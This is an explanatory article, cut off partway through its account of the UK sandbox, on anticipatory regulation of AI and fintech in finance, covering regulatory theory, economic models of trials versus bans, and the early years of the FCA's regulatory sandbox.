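# Anticipatory regulation of AI and other fast-moving technology in finance

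## What anticipatory regulation means and why it was proposed

Anticipatory regulation means regulating a technology before anyone understands its harms well, and planning from the start to learn from the results and revise the rules. Finance was one of the first areas where regulators tried it, and its most contested application in finance is now artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose a bank wants to let an AI system decide whom to lend to, which payments to freeze, and when to move customers' savings between accounts. AI that takes actions as well as giving answers is called agentic AI. The bank has tried the system on past data and likes the results. But neither the bank nor its supervisor knows how the system will behave in a recession, after fraudsters learn to mislead it, or once a million people rely on it. Existing law still requires the bank to treat customers fairly, but lawmakers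 wrote much of it with human staff and simpler software in mind.

A supervisor could let a bank use a new system and step in if something goes wrong. It could forbid the system until the bank proves it safe, which is hard to do without running it. Or it could allow a limited run, with a few thousand customers, a cap on losses and a fixed date for deciding what comes next. Advocates of anticipatory regulation usually favour something like the limited run.

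### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Slow procedures and missing information both contribute. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) points out that a good rule needs a shared understanding of the problem among officials, firms and the public. The faster a technology changes, the harder that understanding is to reach. Governments have also tended to write a rule and then leave it alone, which works badly when the technology it covers keeps changing.

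Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, describes the problems with badly timed regulation in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025). New rules can deter investment if they come too early, or undermine investments firms have already made if they come too late. In the meantime, existing rules may favour established companies, and firms can choose the country with the lightest rules. Cryptocurrency is her main financial example. Before 2017, regulators around the world thought the underlying technology was too immature to regulate. Then companies began selling large numbers of new digital tokens to the public. The EU became the first major jurisdiction to pass a dedicated rulebook only in 2023, after the collapse of the trading platform FTX had convinced many regulators that they needed to regulate the sector.

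David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University, described a deeper difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Passing laws faster would solve the pacing problem but not this dilemma, because legislators still would not know in the early years what to put in the laws.

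In the bank's case, the supervisor could stop the system in its first month with a letter, but would have almost no evidence for doing so. Five years later, the supervisor would have complaint files and loss figures. By then the bank might have let go of the staff who used to do the work, and its rivals might have copied the system.

Collingridge's own remedy was trial and error in which mistakes do little damage. He advised introducing the technology in small steps, keeping it flexible, spreading decisions among many people and learning quickly. Much of what people now call anticipatory regulation builds on that advice. It assumes that small early trials will reveal the harms that matter and that regulators will act on what they find. Even if both assumptions hold, acting early has drawbacks, and economists have built formal models of when the benefits outweigh them.

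### How the idea got its name

In May 2017, Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the British innovation foundation Nesta, made the case for a new kind of regulation in a short essay, *Anticipatory regulation* (Mulgan, 2017). The essay criticized the doctrine, dominant since the 1970s, that regulation should be constant, simple and predictable, with regulators setting the rules and then standing back. Mulgan thought this approach still worked fairly well for stable industries but failed where small firms could become big very fast, because regulators were used to ignoring newcomers until they reached a certain size.

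Mulgan argued that rules should often be iterative, even if that meant some loss of stability, and that finance had arguably led the way. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets, was already letting new firms test products in close contact with its staff. Mulgan had recently heard that more than 24 countries were trying to copy the scheme. Mulgan called for transparency to protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, and acknowledged that the new field had no handbooks "and not much theory".

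*How does anticipatory regulation work?* claims that Nesta coined the phrase "anticipatory regulation" that year. The related term "anticipatory governance" is older. Ahern draws on definitions of it that the scholars Leon Fuerth and David Guston published in 2009 and 2014. Nesta added a focus on the daily practice of regulators.

Harry Armstrong's Nesta working paper, *A working model for anticipatory regulation* (2017), sorted that practice into three modes. In the advisory mode, a regulator helps a firm fit a new product to the existing rules, which mostly stay the same. Dubai's financial regulator, for example, offered a testing licence but said it was proposing no new rules. In the adaptive mode, the rules can change too, generally case by case. Armstrong placed the FCA's scheme in this mode and noted that legislation often limits how far a regulator can go. In the anticipatory mode,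 the regulator may start work before the technology is ready for use. It does its own research, involves citizens, cities and charities as well as firms, and tries to work out where society wants to be in 10 to 20 years. It relies more on standards and guidelines than on binding rules.

In the bank's case, an advisory supervisor would explain how to record the system's decisions so that the normal complaints process still works. An adaptive one might waive a requirement for a human signature, watch what happens and then amend the requirement for everyone. An anticipatory one would have studied automated money management, and asked the public about it, before any bank applied. All three modes together are also called anticipatory regulation, which has caused lasting confusion. Armstrong found little evidence that any regulator was working in all three modes.

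Nesta also settled on six principles:

- **Inclusive and collaborative:** involve the public where a technology raises ethical questions, and use the abilities of businesses, cities and civil society.
- **Future-facing:** develop strategies that can cope with uncertainty.
- **Proactive:** engage with innovators early, because problems may grow quickly.
- **Iterative:** test a rule and let it evolve, instead of solving a problem once and leaving it.
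- **Outcomes-based:** check whether companies achieve well-defined goals.
- **Decentralised experimentation:** let different places try different answers where no national or global standard exists yet.

In Nesta's *Renewing Regulation* (2019), Armstrong and two co-authors wrote that the principles of anticipatory regulation "do not imply more or less regulation". They also admitted that there was little robust evidence about which practices work, and asked the government to set aside at least 10 per cent of any fund in this area for evaluation.

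### From a British foundation to the OECD

The OECD took up a very similar approach, which it called agile regulation. On 6 October 2021 its member governments adopted the *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, which is not legally binding. It overlaps with most of Nesta's principles, calling for systematic searches for emerging technologies, rules that focus on outcomes, and more testing under supervision.

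The accompanying *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* describes the aim as a move from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn". The OECD's experts warned that flexible rules give officials more discretion, which can reduce predictability and legal protection for firms and citizens. Where a regulator exempts a firm from a rule to allow a test, the experts wanted the exemption to address a well-defined gap, run for a limited time and include safeguards for the public. They also suggested that an independent body could oversee such exemptions to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

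In its 2025 chapter, the OECD called on governments to adopt an anticipatory approach, but its survey showed that few had changed their routines. Only about a third of members had adapted their assessments of proposed rules to take account of innovation. Fewer still had adapted their evaluations of existing rules, which are needed to learn from the approach.

Nesta returned to anticipatory regulation in September 2025 through Challenge Works, the part of the foundation that runs innovation prizes. Mealings, Torres Alam and Dyson (2025) judged the idea influential. They found its principles in a 2019 British government white paper and in the Agile Nations network of 2020, and called supervised testing schemes a standard feature of regulatory practice.

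They also acknowledged what had gone wrong. Critics say that rules about outcomes gave firms flexibility but removed certainty, which made the flexibility too risky to use. The future had become harder to predict and therefore harder to act on. Consulting more people made coordination harder and decisions slower. Their revised principles ask regulators to be collaborative, lead-taking, systems-first, confidence-building, goal-oriented and learning. The largest change is in "lead-taking", which now asks regulators to steer industries towards public goals as well as make room for innovators.

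Challenge Works has an interest in this verdict. It earns some of its income from projects with regulators, and the tools it recommends include the challenge prizes it runs. Most of its evidence for success concerns how widely governments have adopted the methods, rather than whether consumers ended up better protected or useful products arrived sooner.

Mealings and colleagues also accept that innovators may sometimes help write standards, or even enforce them, where their interests match the regulator's. They cite Japanese rules for self-driving vehicles, where a serious crash would hurt the industry as well as the victims. That reasoning fits finance less well, because a bank can profit for years from a product that is bad for its customers.

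### Ahern's three elements and the tools

Ahern offers the clearest breakdown of the field, dividing it into foresight, experimentation and learning. She prefers the term "anticipatory governance", but her three elements are a convenient way to organize the tools regulators use.

Foresight means working out what may be coming. Its basic tool is **horizon scanning**, the systematic search for early signs of new technologies and their risks. A research hub at the FCA, for example, follows quantum computing and artificially generated data, among other things. Ahern compares the work to panning for gold, because staff sift through a lot of material for an occasional find. The right conclusion may well be that it is too early to act.

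Experimentation means trying a product or a rule on a small scale. A **regulatory sandbox** mainly tests products. It lets selected firms try one for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The FCA's sandbox, which opened in 2016, was the model for most of the others. A **pilot regime** tests the rules themselves. It is a temporary set of rules, open to those who qualify, that lawmakers use to decide what the permanent rules should be. Canada's transport department ran such a trial when it let flight schools train pilots in light sport aircraft, which its rules normally prohibited, and collected data on reliability, noise and emissions.

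Both may need a legal basis, because many regulators have no power to set a rule aside. An **experimentation clause** is a legal provision that gives an authority the power to grant case-by-case flexibility for a test. Under the EU's directive on industrial emissions, authorities can exempt a plant from certain emission limits for up to nine months. Ahern wants such clauses to be narrow, to give the authority discretion over whether to grant permission, and to let it withdraw that permission.

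Learning means using the results, and two kinds of provision can push lawmakers to do so. A **sunset clause** ends a law or rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Utah's legislature put one in its 2024 statute on AI. A **review clause** requires a law to be evaluated by a set date, but the law continues unless lawmakers change it. The OECD's 2021 Recommendation has one, which required a committee to report on the Recommendation's continued relevance within five years.

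**Outcomes-based regulation**, which does not belong to any one of Ahern's elements, sets the result a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. For example, a regulator might set a maximum collision rate for self-driving cars without prescribing how the cars should brake. Such a rule is more likely to keep working when the technology changes, provided that someone can measure the result.

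Ahern advocates this approach but acknowledges that systematic evaluations are rare and that no empirical study yet connects experiments of this kind with better policy. Her account also makes it hard to say what would count as failure. She argues that a change of direction is usually part of learning rather than a mistake, and that the only real failures are neglecting to prepare and neglecting to study what went wrong. That attitude is sensible for an official who has to admit an error, but it is too generous as a standard for judging the approach, because a series of bad rules would pass as long as each was carefully reviewed before another bad one replaced it. A stricter test would be whether a regulator learned something it could not have learned with fewer resources, and whether the rules changed as a result.

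### How it differs from waiting and from precaution

A **wait-and-see approach** relies on existing rules and adds none until harm or a clear gap appears. Ahern regards the passive version as a form of under-regulation and points to FTX as a warning. But waiting has more merit than that example suggests. Existing law is often broader than it looks, and the OECD reports that many governments find that several elements of their present systems still work in the digital age. A regulator practising anticipatory regulation may also decide to add no rules, and outsiders can find it very hard to tell the two approaches apart. The difference is that the anticipatory regulator has looked for evidence and has some plan for what would change its mind.

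A **precautionary approach** restricts an activity until there is enough evidence that it is safe. In a milder version, the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require developers to prove in advance that a product will do no harm, and critics object that almost nothing new could meet that standard. Ahern generally favours early trials and would use precaution only when needed.

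Wait-and-see, precaution and anticipatory regulation can be compared by who bears the consequences of not knowing whether a product is harmful. Under wait-and-see, customers suffer if it is. Under precaution, the developer loses out, along with everyone who would have benefited from a good product. Anticipatory regulation is meant to produce the missing evidence while limiting the harm, by exposing a few people to a monitored risk.

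Anticipatory regulation can mean tightening rules early or relaxing them early, so the label alone is little guide to whether customers will have more protection or less. Ahern counts the EU's AI Act, which adds duties, as one of the most striking products of regulatory foresight. European officials began work on it when much about the technology was still unknown, and systems that generate text and images arrived while legislators were still debating it. She also counts sandboxes and experimentation clauses, which can lift duties, as products of such foresight. A consumer group that wants to ban automated loan refusals for two years, pending a study, could fairly call its proposal anticipatory. So could a bank that wants a two-year exemption from having to explain those refusals, if it agreed to report the results.

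### Why AI in finance is a hard case

Three kinds of harm make AI in finance difficult for this approach, and its tools do not suit all of them equally well.

The most familiar harm is an unfair or opaque decision about a customer. A model that learns from past lending can reproduce past discrimination, even if the bank removes race and sex from the data, because a postcode or a spending pattern may stand in for them. Someone whose application fails may never get a proper reason, since the bank's own staff may be unable to reconstruct one. Even when a system's reasoning is inscrutable, a regulator can require good records, suitable training data and a person with the power to reverse a decision, so Mealings and colleagues go too far in concluding that only outcomes are left to regulate. The OECD notes that rules about outcomes are most common where authorities can easily set and monitor a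 target, and that more research is needed on how well they work for digital technologies. Setting a target is hard in lending because people disagree about how to measure fairness. A supervised test is still better suited to finding this harm than the others, if it includes enough of the people likely to suffer from it.

A second danger is that if many banks and funds use models built with similar methods on similar data, those models may sell the same assets, or cut off credit to the same borrowers, at the same moment. Each decision could be prudent for the firm that makes it, but together they could deepen a crash. This is a **system-wide harm**, one that arises from the combined actions of many firms. A single firm's test, such as the bank's trial with a few thousand customers, would not reveal it. To look for such effects, a supervisor would have to compare models across firms or simulate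 a market in which many of them trade at once.

The last is dependence on a few suppliers. Few banks can build the most capable models themselves, so many of them may rent the same ones, running on the same companies' computers. An outage or a faulty update could then affect all of those banks on the same day. A financial supervisor also has much more power over a bank than over its technology supplier. Testing can make the Collingridge dilemma worse here, because each successful trial gives other banks a reason to buy from the same supplier, and the more of them do so, the harder it becomes for any of them to leave.

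## When it pays to regulate before the harms are known

Whether a limited run is better than a ban or immediate adoption depends mainly on how likely the run is to expose a harm and whether anyone can undo the adoption later.

### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new technology, such as an AI system that manages household savings, could be used for two periods. The probability that it is harmful is 0.2. Full adoption yields 10 per period if the technology is harmless and minus 50 per period if it is harmful. The regulator wants the highest expected total and counts both periods equally.

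A ban is worth 0.

Full adoption yields an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2 in the first period, after which everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If society can reverse the adoption, it keeps the technology only if it is harmless, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the total is 6. If society cannot reverse it, the second period is worth −2 again and the total is −4. With the same odds and payoffs, adopting at once is better than a ban if adoption is reversible and worse if it is not, which is why the Collingridge dilemma matters for timing.

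Now suppose the regulator allows a trial at one-tenth scale, followed by full adoption unless the trial reveals a harm. The first period is worth a tenth of −2, or −0.2. Let q be the chance that the trial reveals a harm that exists. The second period can then go three ways:

- The technology is harmless (probability 0.8). Full adoption yields 10, which adds 8 to the expected total.
- It is harmful and the trial reveals this (probability 0.2 × q). The regulator withdraws it, which adds 0.
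- It is harmful and the trial misses this (probability 0.2 × (1 − q)). Full adoption yields −50, which adds −10 × (1 − q), or 10q − 10.

The trial's total is −0.2 + 8 + 10q − 10 = 10q − 2.2. The trial beats a ban when q exceeds 0.22 and reversible full adoption when q exceeds 0.82. It always beats irreversible full adoption, because even a useless trial delays most of the damage by one period.

| q | Value of the trial | Best choice if full adoption is reversible | Best choice if it is irreversible |
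|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.2 | Full adoption | Ban |
| 0.22 | 0 | Full adoption | Trial or ban |
| 0.50 | 2.8 | Full adoption | Trial |
| 0.82 | 6 | Trial or full adoption | Trial |
| 1.00 | 7.8 | Trial | Trial |

The table assumes that the regulator can always undo the trial itself. If even that tenth were permanent, the trial would need a q of about 0.24 to beat a ban.

A trial with a low q does worse than a ban because it gives false reassurance. When q is 0.1, a clean result lowers the probability of harm only from 20 to about 18 per cent, but adoption in the second period is worthwhile only if that probability is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. A regulator who knew that q was so low should refuse full adoption whatever the trial showed, and so would have no reason to run it.

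### Why trials miss system-wide harms

The value of q can be high for unfair lending decisions, because a few thousand cases may be enough to show that a model wrongly rejects one group of applicants twice as often as another. It is low for system-wide harms, because the harm may not exist yet at the scale of a trial. For example, one bank's savings system can sell shares in a falling market without moving the price. Repeating the trial at ten banks, one after another, would show no harm for the same reason.

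Trials are also short. If a harm appears only in a downturn, and downturns come one year in ten, a one-year trial has a q of 0.1 at best.

Economists disagree about how q, the chance that a trial detects a harm, grows with the size of the trial. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that q equals the share of full adoption. A one-tenth trial then has a q of 0.1 and does worse than a ban. In the invented example, each further tenth of first-period adoption would add 0.8 to the total. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology everywhere at once or not at all, if society can reverse it. Full adoption would still beat a ban with a probability of harm as high as 28 per cent, because the information gained would be worth the expected first-period loss. Gans finds that a partial first step can be best when adoption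 is irreversible.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful about small trials because they assume that the first few users reveal more than later ones. For example, if q rises with the square root of the trial's size and only full release gives certainty, a one-tenth trial has a q of about 0.32. At that value, the trial is better than a ban but not better than reversible full adoption.

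Neither assumption fits a harm that occurs only above some level of adoption. If a crash requires half the market to use similar models, q is zero at one-tenth scale and remains zero until adoption is large enough to be dangerous. Raising q for such harms would require market simulations or comparisons across firms.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: when slower adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when a society should slow down a technology that it expects to be useful. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that still uses it, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. They assume that better versions do more damage because misuse draws on the same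 capabilities as good use.

Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − G)]

N and O are a sector's output with the new and the old technology. On the right-hand side, μ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracketed term is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which forgoes the old technology's future output and suffers damage of d times the new technology's output. r is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. If η is zero,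 the right-hand side is zero and there is no reason to wait, because everyone would switch back on the day of the disaster.

The best adoption path starts slowly, with the sectors where damage would be smallest, and usually speeds up later. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent and its expected arrival at 20 years. They assumed that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage ranged from one to five times output. Full adoption then took about 40 years if the new technology grew by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grew by 3.8 per cent.

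A technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage it could do would exceed its output. Faster growth means larger damage if things go wrong, and when the long-run benefits are huge, a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too fast because they ignore part of the harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since those most dangerous to society can be the most profitable. A uniform tax on the technology would delay everyone without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-damage sectors decide freely whether to use it while barring high-damage ones until a set date, and they prove that some version of this policy improves on no regulation. They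 call it a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised test. In finance, it might mean letting banks use AI to summarize documents years before letting them use it to trade.

The model's main weakness for finance is its assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, however little it is used. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That may be true of fraud or disinformation, but some harms arise only when many firms use similar models. Slow adoption would then bring years without such harm whether or not the technology is dangerous, and the regulator would grow confident without good reason. Gans recommends adopting quickly largely because he replaces this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they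 leave the question to later work. They also warn that the inputs are highly uncertain, so the 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Koh and Sanguanmoo: free experiments up to a hard cap

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume the regulator understands how learning works and knows as much as the firms do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop both assumptions. In their model, a firm expands a technology step by step and cannot reverse the expansion. It accepts more risk than the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, which cannot see what the firm has learned or predict what it will learn next.

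Koh and Sanguanmoo, also economists at MIT, find the worst result each policy could produce across every way the firm might learn, then choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In their 2025 revision, they also let the firm's appetite for risk vary.

The best policy is to allow free experimentation up to a hard cap. The regulator neither taxes nor subsidizes further expansion below the cap, and it forbids expansion beyond it. It sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself, using only its own information.

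The proof starts with the case where the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not. No policy can then do better than the regulator's own choice of when to stop, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The proof then shows that the firm's private knowledge never makes the result worse under the cap. If the firm stops early, it must have learned something discouraging, and a regulator with less appetite for risk would have stopped on the same evidence. If the firm continues to the cap, it stops where the regulator would have.

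Without a cap, the danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. In the invented example, society gains from another period of full adoption only if the probability of harm is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. A firm that bears 20 of the 50 in losses would go ahead at any probability below one in three. Suppose a few months without harm lower its estimate from 20 to 18 per cent. The firm is more confident, but society would still want it to stop. This pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as in a market crash, because each month without one is mildly encouraging.

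A tax can correct the firm's incentives at today's level of confidence, but the firm may grow more confident and expand past the point where society would stop. Small differences in risk aversion can matter a great deal. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples with a simple tax, the regulator has a risk-aversion score of 2. The regulator's worst-case loss levels off as the technology expands if the firm's score is 1.6, but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

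Subsidies cause a different problem, because a firm that receives money or official promotion for continuing has less reason to stop when its own results look bad.

The regulator should adjust the cap as it learns, but should not raise it merely because a firm is confident. Firms with excellent evidence and firms that are only weakly optimistic will both reach the cap and ask for more room. In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the boundary "must be responsive only to changes in the regulator's belief". The regulator can still raise the cap in response to a firm's data, if it has examined the data and changed its own mind. This makes technical staff more valuable, since a regulator that cannot assess the evidence has no good grounds for raising the cap.

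This policy handles a low q better than the trial in the invented example. The trial leads to full adoption unless someone finds a problem, but under the cap, a regulator that has learned nothing leaves the limit unchanged. Society may lose the benefits of some good products, but it avoids the full loss from a bad one.

Unlike a real financial market, this model has only one firm, and it offers no practical method for setting the cap. Caps on individual firms may also add up to a large total. Fifty firms with 10,000 customers each have half a million between them, and if all fifty rent the same AI model, they are in effect running one large experiment. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it here because the possible losses are so large and the regulator knows so little about what firms are learning.

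A follow-up, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by limiting how much a technology can expand in each period, and the limit again depends on what the regulator has learned. A related model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), suggests caution about promising firms a quick decision. In that model, which concerns the most advanced AI, a government can guarantee both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay only if it knows that safety research will produce results at some minimum rate. A financial regulator that promises a safe trial and a decision within a year makes a similar assumption about how fast it will learn.

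### Four rival positions

The models help show what is at stake in an older argument among lawyers and policy analysts about who should have to prove what before a product spreads.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for **permissionless innovation**, the title of his 2014 book. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a strong case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with lesser problems as they appear. Thierer's best argument is that the harm from caution is hard to see. The victims of a bad product complain, while people who would have gained from a product that never appeared do not know what they missed. His essay for the American Enterprise Institute, *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, adds that regulators cannot oversee every innovation and quickly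 run out of staff and money if they try.

The invented example supports Thierer where adoption is reversible, since few trials will have a q above 0.82. The best reply is that his approach works only if someone can stop the harms and firms can pay for them. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that holding firms liable after harm occurs beats restricting them in advance in many scenarios. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so a small lender or trading firm that helped set off a crash could pay for only a tiny part of the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the excessive borrowing before the 2008 crisis as a sign that liability is too weak a restraint in finance.

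The legal scholar Saule Omarova drew nearly the opposite lesson from that crisis. In *License to Deal* (2012), she proposed requiring firms to get a licence before selling a complex financial product. The firm would have to show that the product served a real economic purpose, that the firm could manage the risks, and that the product would not endanger the financial system. Her strongest point is that somebody would have to consider the system-wide effects before the product had customers and lobbyists defending it. Before 2008, many derivatives made sense to the two parties who signed them, but no official was responsible for asking what would happen if everyone held them.

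Guerreiro and colleagues partly support pre-approval. In their model, the regulator does best by either allowing immediate release or requiring a test on a limited number of users, then approving or withdrawing the product after any test. This works even if developers privately underestimate the risks, whereas taxes generally fail because the regulator does not know what the developers believe. This policy is milder than Omarova's plan, since some products could go straight to market and none would have to prove an economic purpose.

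The main objection to Omarova's proposal is that officials would have to judge a product that nobody has used. If Gans is right that harms show up mainly through adoption, a review on paper would miss many dangers and block many good products. AI suppliers may also update their models every few weeks, and approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is safe. Pre-approval looks more reasonable for a narrow class of products that could do great damage and would be hard to withdraw, roughly the class that Acemoglu and Lensman would delay.

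Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, argues for a precautionary approach to financial AI in *Driverless Finance*, a 2020 article that she expanded into a book in 2022. She argues that automated trading, lending and investment can make the financial system faster, more complex and more uniform, and therefore more fragile. Because a collapse would do so much damage, she thinks regulators should act before they have proof, and should get involved in how firms design their algorithms while the technology is still young enough to influence. She also criticizes regulatory sandboxes, pointing out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that they have known benefits for the firms in them but unknown effects on everyone else.

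Allen's argument for precaution is strongest for harms like a crash, which trials handle poorly because it is hard to detect in advance and impossible to undo. In the invented example, a ban beats both alternatives when adoption is irreversible and q is below 0.22. The best reply is that precaution has no clear stopping point. If the harm appears only through use, waiting produces no evidence, and a temporary restriction could last indefinitely. The existing system is not a safe baseline either, since human traders also panic together. A cap on the total use of a risky technology would address much of Allen's concern and still let the regulator learn something, but it would have to cover the whole market and not just each firm.

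In their 2019 paper *Adaptive Regulation*, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University propose **planned adaptive regulation**. Regulators have always changed rules after a disaster or a change of government, but Bennear and Wiener want them to plan for revision from the start, by deciding what data to collect and when to review the rule. A rule might also adjust automatically when some measure reaches a set level. The invented example shows why planning matters, since the trial is worth running only if somebody collects the evidence and has the power to act on it in the second period. Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* makes a similar case to legislators, who may hesitate to pass a technology law if they expect to be stuck with its mistakes for years. The legal scholar Roberta Romano goes further and would have financial laws expire unless lawmakers renew them.

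Planned changes also have drawbacks. Firms may put off investments if they expect the rules to change, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule that works. Automatic adjustment avoids some of the lobbying, but officials must choose a measure for it in advance, which is hard when they do not yet know what the harm will look like. Planning a review also does not by itself raise q. If the trial could never have revealed the harm, officials will know little more at the review than when they started.

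## The UK's regulatory sandbox for financial firms since 2016

The FCA opened its sandbox, the first for financial firms, in mid-2016. Ten years later, there is reasonable evidence on whether firms that use it raise more money, but very little on whether their customers are safer or the rules are better.

### A method borrowed from medicine

In 2014 George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, to review financial technology, or fintech. Walport's review, *FinTech Futures*, came out in March 2015. He expected fintech to help people whom banks had neglected but also to bring new kinds of fraud, and he wanted horizon scanning to catch such risks early. He also recommended a regulatory sandbox, and in that month's Budget Osborne gave the FCA the job of developing one, according to the government's *Science advice driving innovation*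 (2025). Walport had based the idea on clinical trials of medicines, according to Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its plan for the sandbox, *Regulatory sandbox*, in November 2015. It argued that uncertainty about rules could lengthen a product's route to market by about a third, cost about 8 per cent of its lifetime revenue and lower a company's valuation by about 15 per cent. The FCA took these figures from studies of medical technology and drugs. Officials hoped that a sandbox would bring more products to market, help firms raise money and let the FCA build in consumer protection before a product spread. They also wanted Britain to remain Europe's leading centre for fintech.

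The sandbox resembles a clinical trial only in part. The FCA considered testing products only on customers who gave informed consent, as drug trials do, but saw problems with making that the general rule. Inexperienced customers might not understand which rights they had given up, and cautious people would stay out, so the results would describe only bolder customers. More importantly, a drug regulator uses the trial results to decide whether the drug may go on sale, whereas in the FCA's scheme the firm decides whether to launch after the FCA has reviewed its final report. A new firm does need the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence, but for that it has to show that it meets the normal requirements for a business of its type, not that its product beat the alternatives.

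### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes an unnamed early participant that offered a guarantee to people moving house. If the company did not sell a customer's home within 90 days, it would lend the customer 95 per cent of the home's market value, interest-free.

An applicant like this one must meet five criteria. Its product must be for the UK financial market, be genuinely new and offer a good prospect of benefit to consumers. The firm must also need a live test and have prepared enough to run one. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2018), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, adds that applicants needed a head office and staff in the UK, and contracts with any partners the test relied on. The house-sale company could argue that it needed a live test because desk research would never show whether sellers wanted its guarantee or whether it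 could find buyers in time.

If the FCA accepts a firm's proposal, it assigns a case officer, who designs the test with the firm. They agree on how many customers will take part, how long the test will run, what to measure, how often to report and how to protect the customers. They also choose among four legal tools. In the early years, the FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year.

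| Tool | What the firm gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | A licence to do regulated business, but only on the scale of the test | The firm must first meet requirements in proportion to the test |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's view of how a rule applies, which protects a firm that follows it from FCA action | The rule itself stays the same |
| No enforcement action letter | A promise that the FCA will not act against the test if the firm keeps to the agreed conditions | It covers only tests that the FCA believes to be lawful, and the firm remains liable to its customers |
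| Waiver | Permission to depart from an FCA rule | The rule must be unduly burdensome or miss its purpose, and the waiver must not harm the FCA's objectives |

The waiver is the only one of the four tools that sets a rule aside, and in 2015 the FCA could not waive anything that came from EU law, which covered much of finance. The FCA also concluded that EU law made it impractical to let firms test without a licence. In the first year, it used restricted authorisation most. The British sandbox has therefore mainly been a supervised way of entering the existing system, although people often describe sandboxes as places where rules do not apply. This makes it closer to Armstrong's advisory mode than to the adaptive mode, where Armstrong placed it.

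The FCA negotiates the safeguards for each test. They can include informed consent, a promise to cover all losses, or the right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and to claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. A waiver can weaken these rights, because the compensation scheme then pays only if the firm has also broken general law, for example through negligence. The FCA made the house-sale company hold more capital than the regulations required, so that it could pay for the loans on any homes it failed to sell. The FCA also required several firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee a full refund if the money disappeared. Firms testing automated financial advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check the recommendations.

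Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first two cohorts used its plan, because too few customers had signed up. Firms that finish the test can launch the product, change it or drop it.

The house-sale company found more demand than it expected. It tried several prices and, according to the FCA, settled on one that gave customers better value. The FCA did not publish how many homes the company sold within 90 days or how many loans it had to make, though these were the most important numbers for judging the guarantee. The danger is that the housing market freezes and many customers claim their loans at once. A few months of sales in a normal market could not show how the company would cope with that, so customers had to rely on the extra capital.

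### What the FCA counted after a year

In its first two cohorts, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had run a test or were running one. The other nine could not run a test, in some cases because they had not secured a partner.

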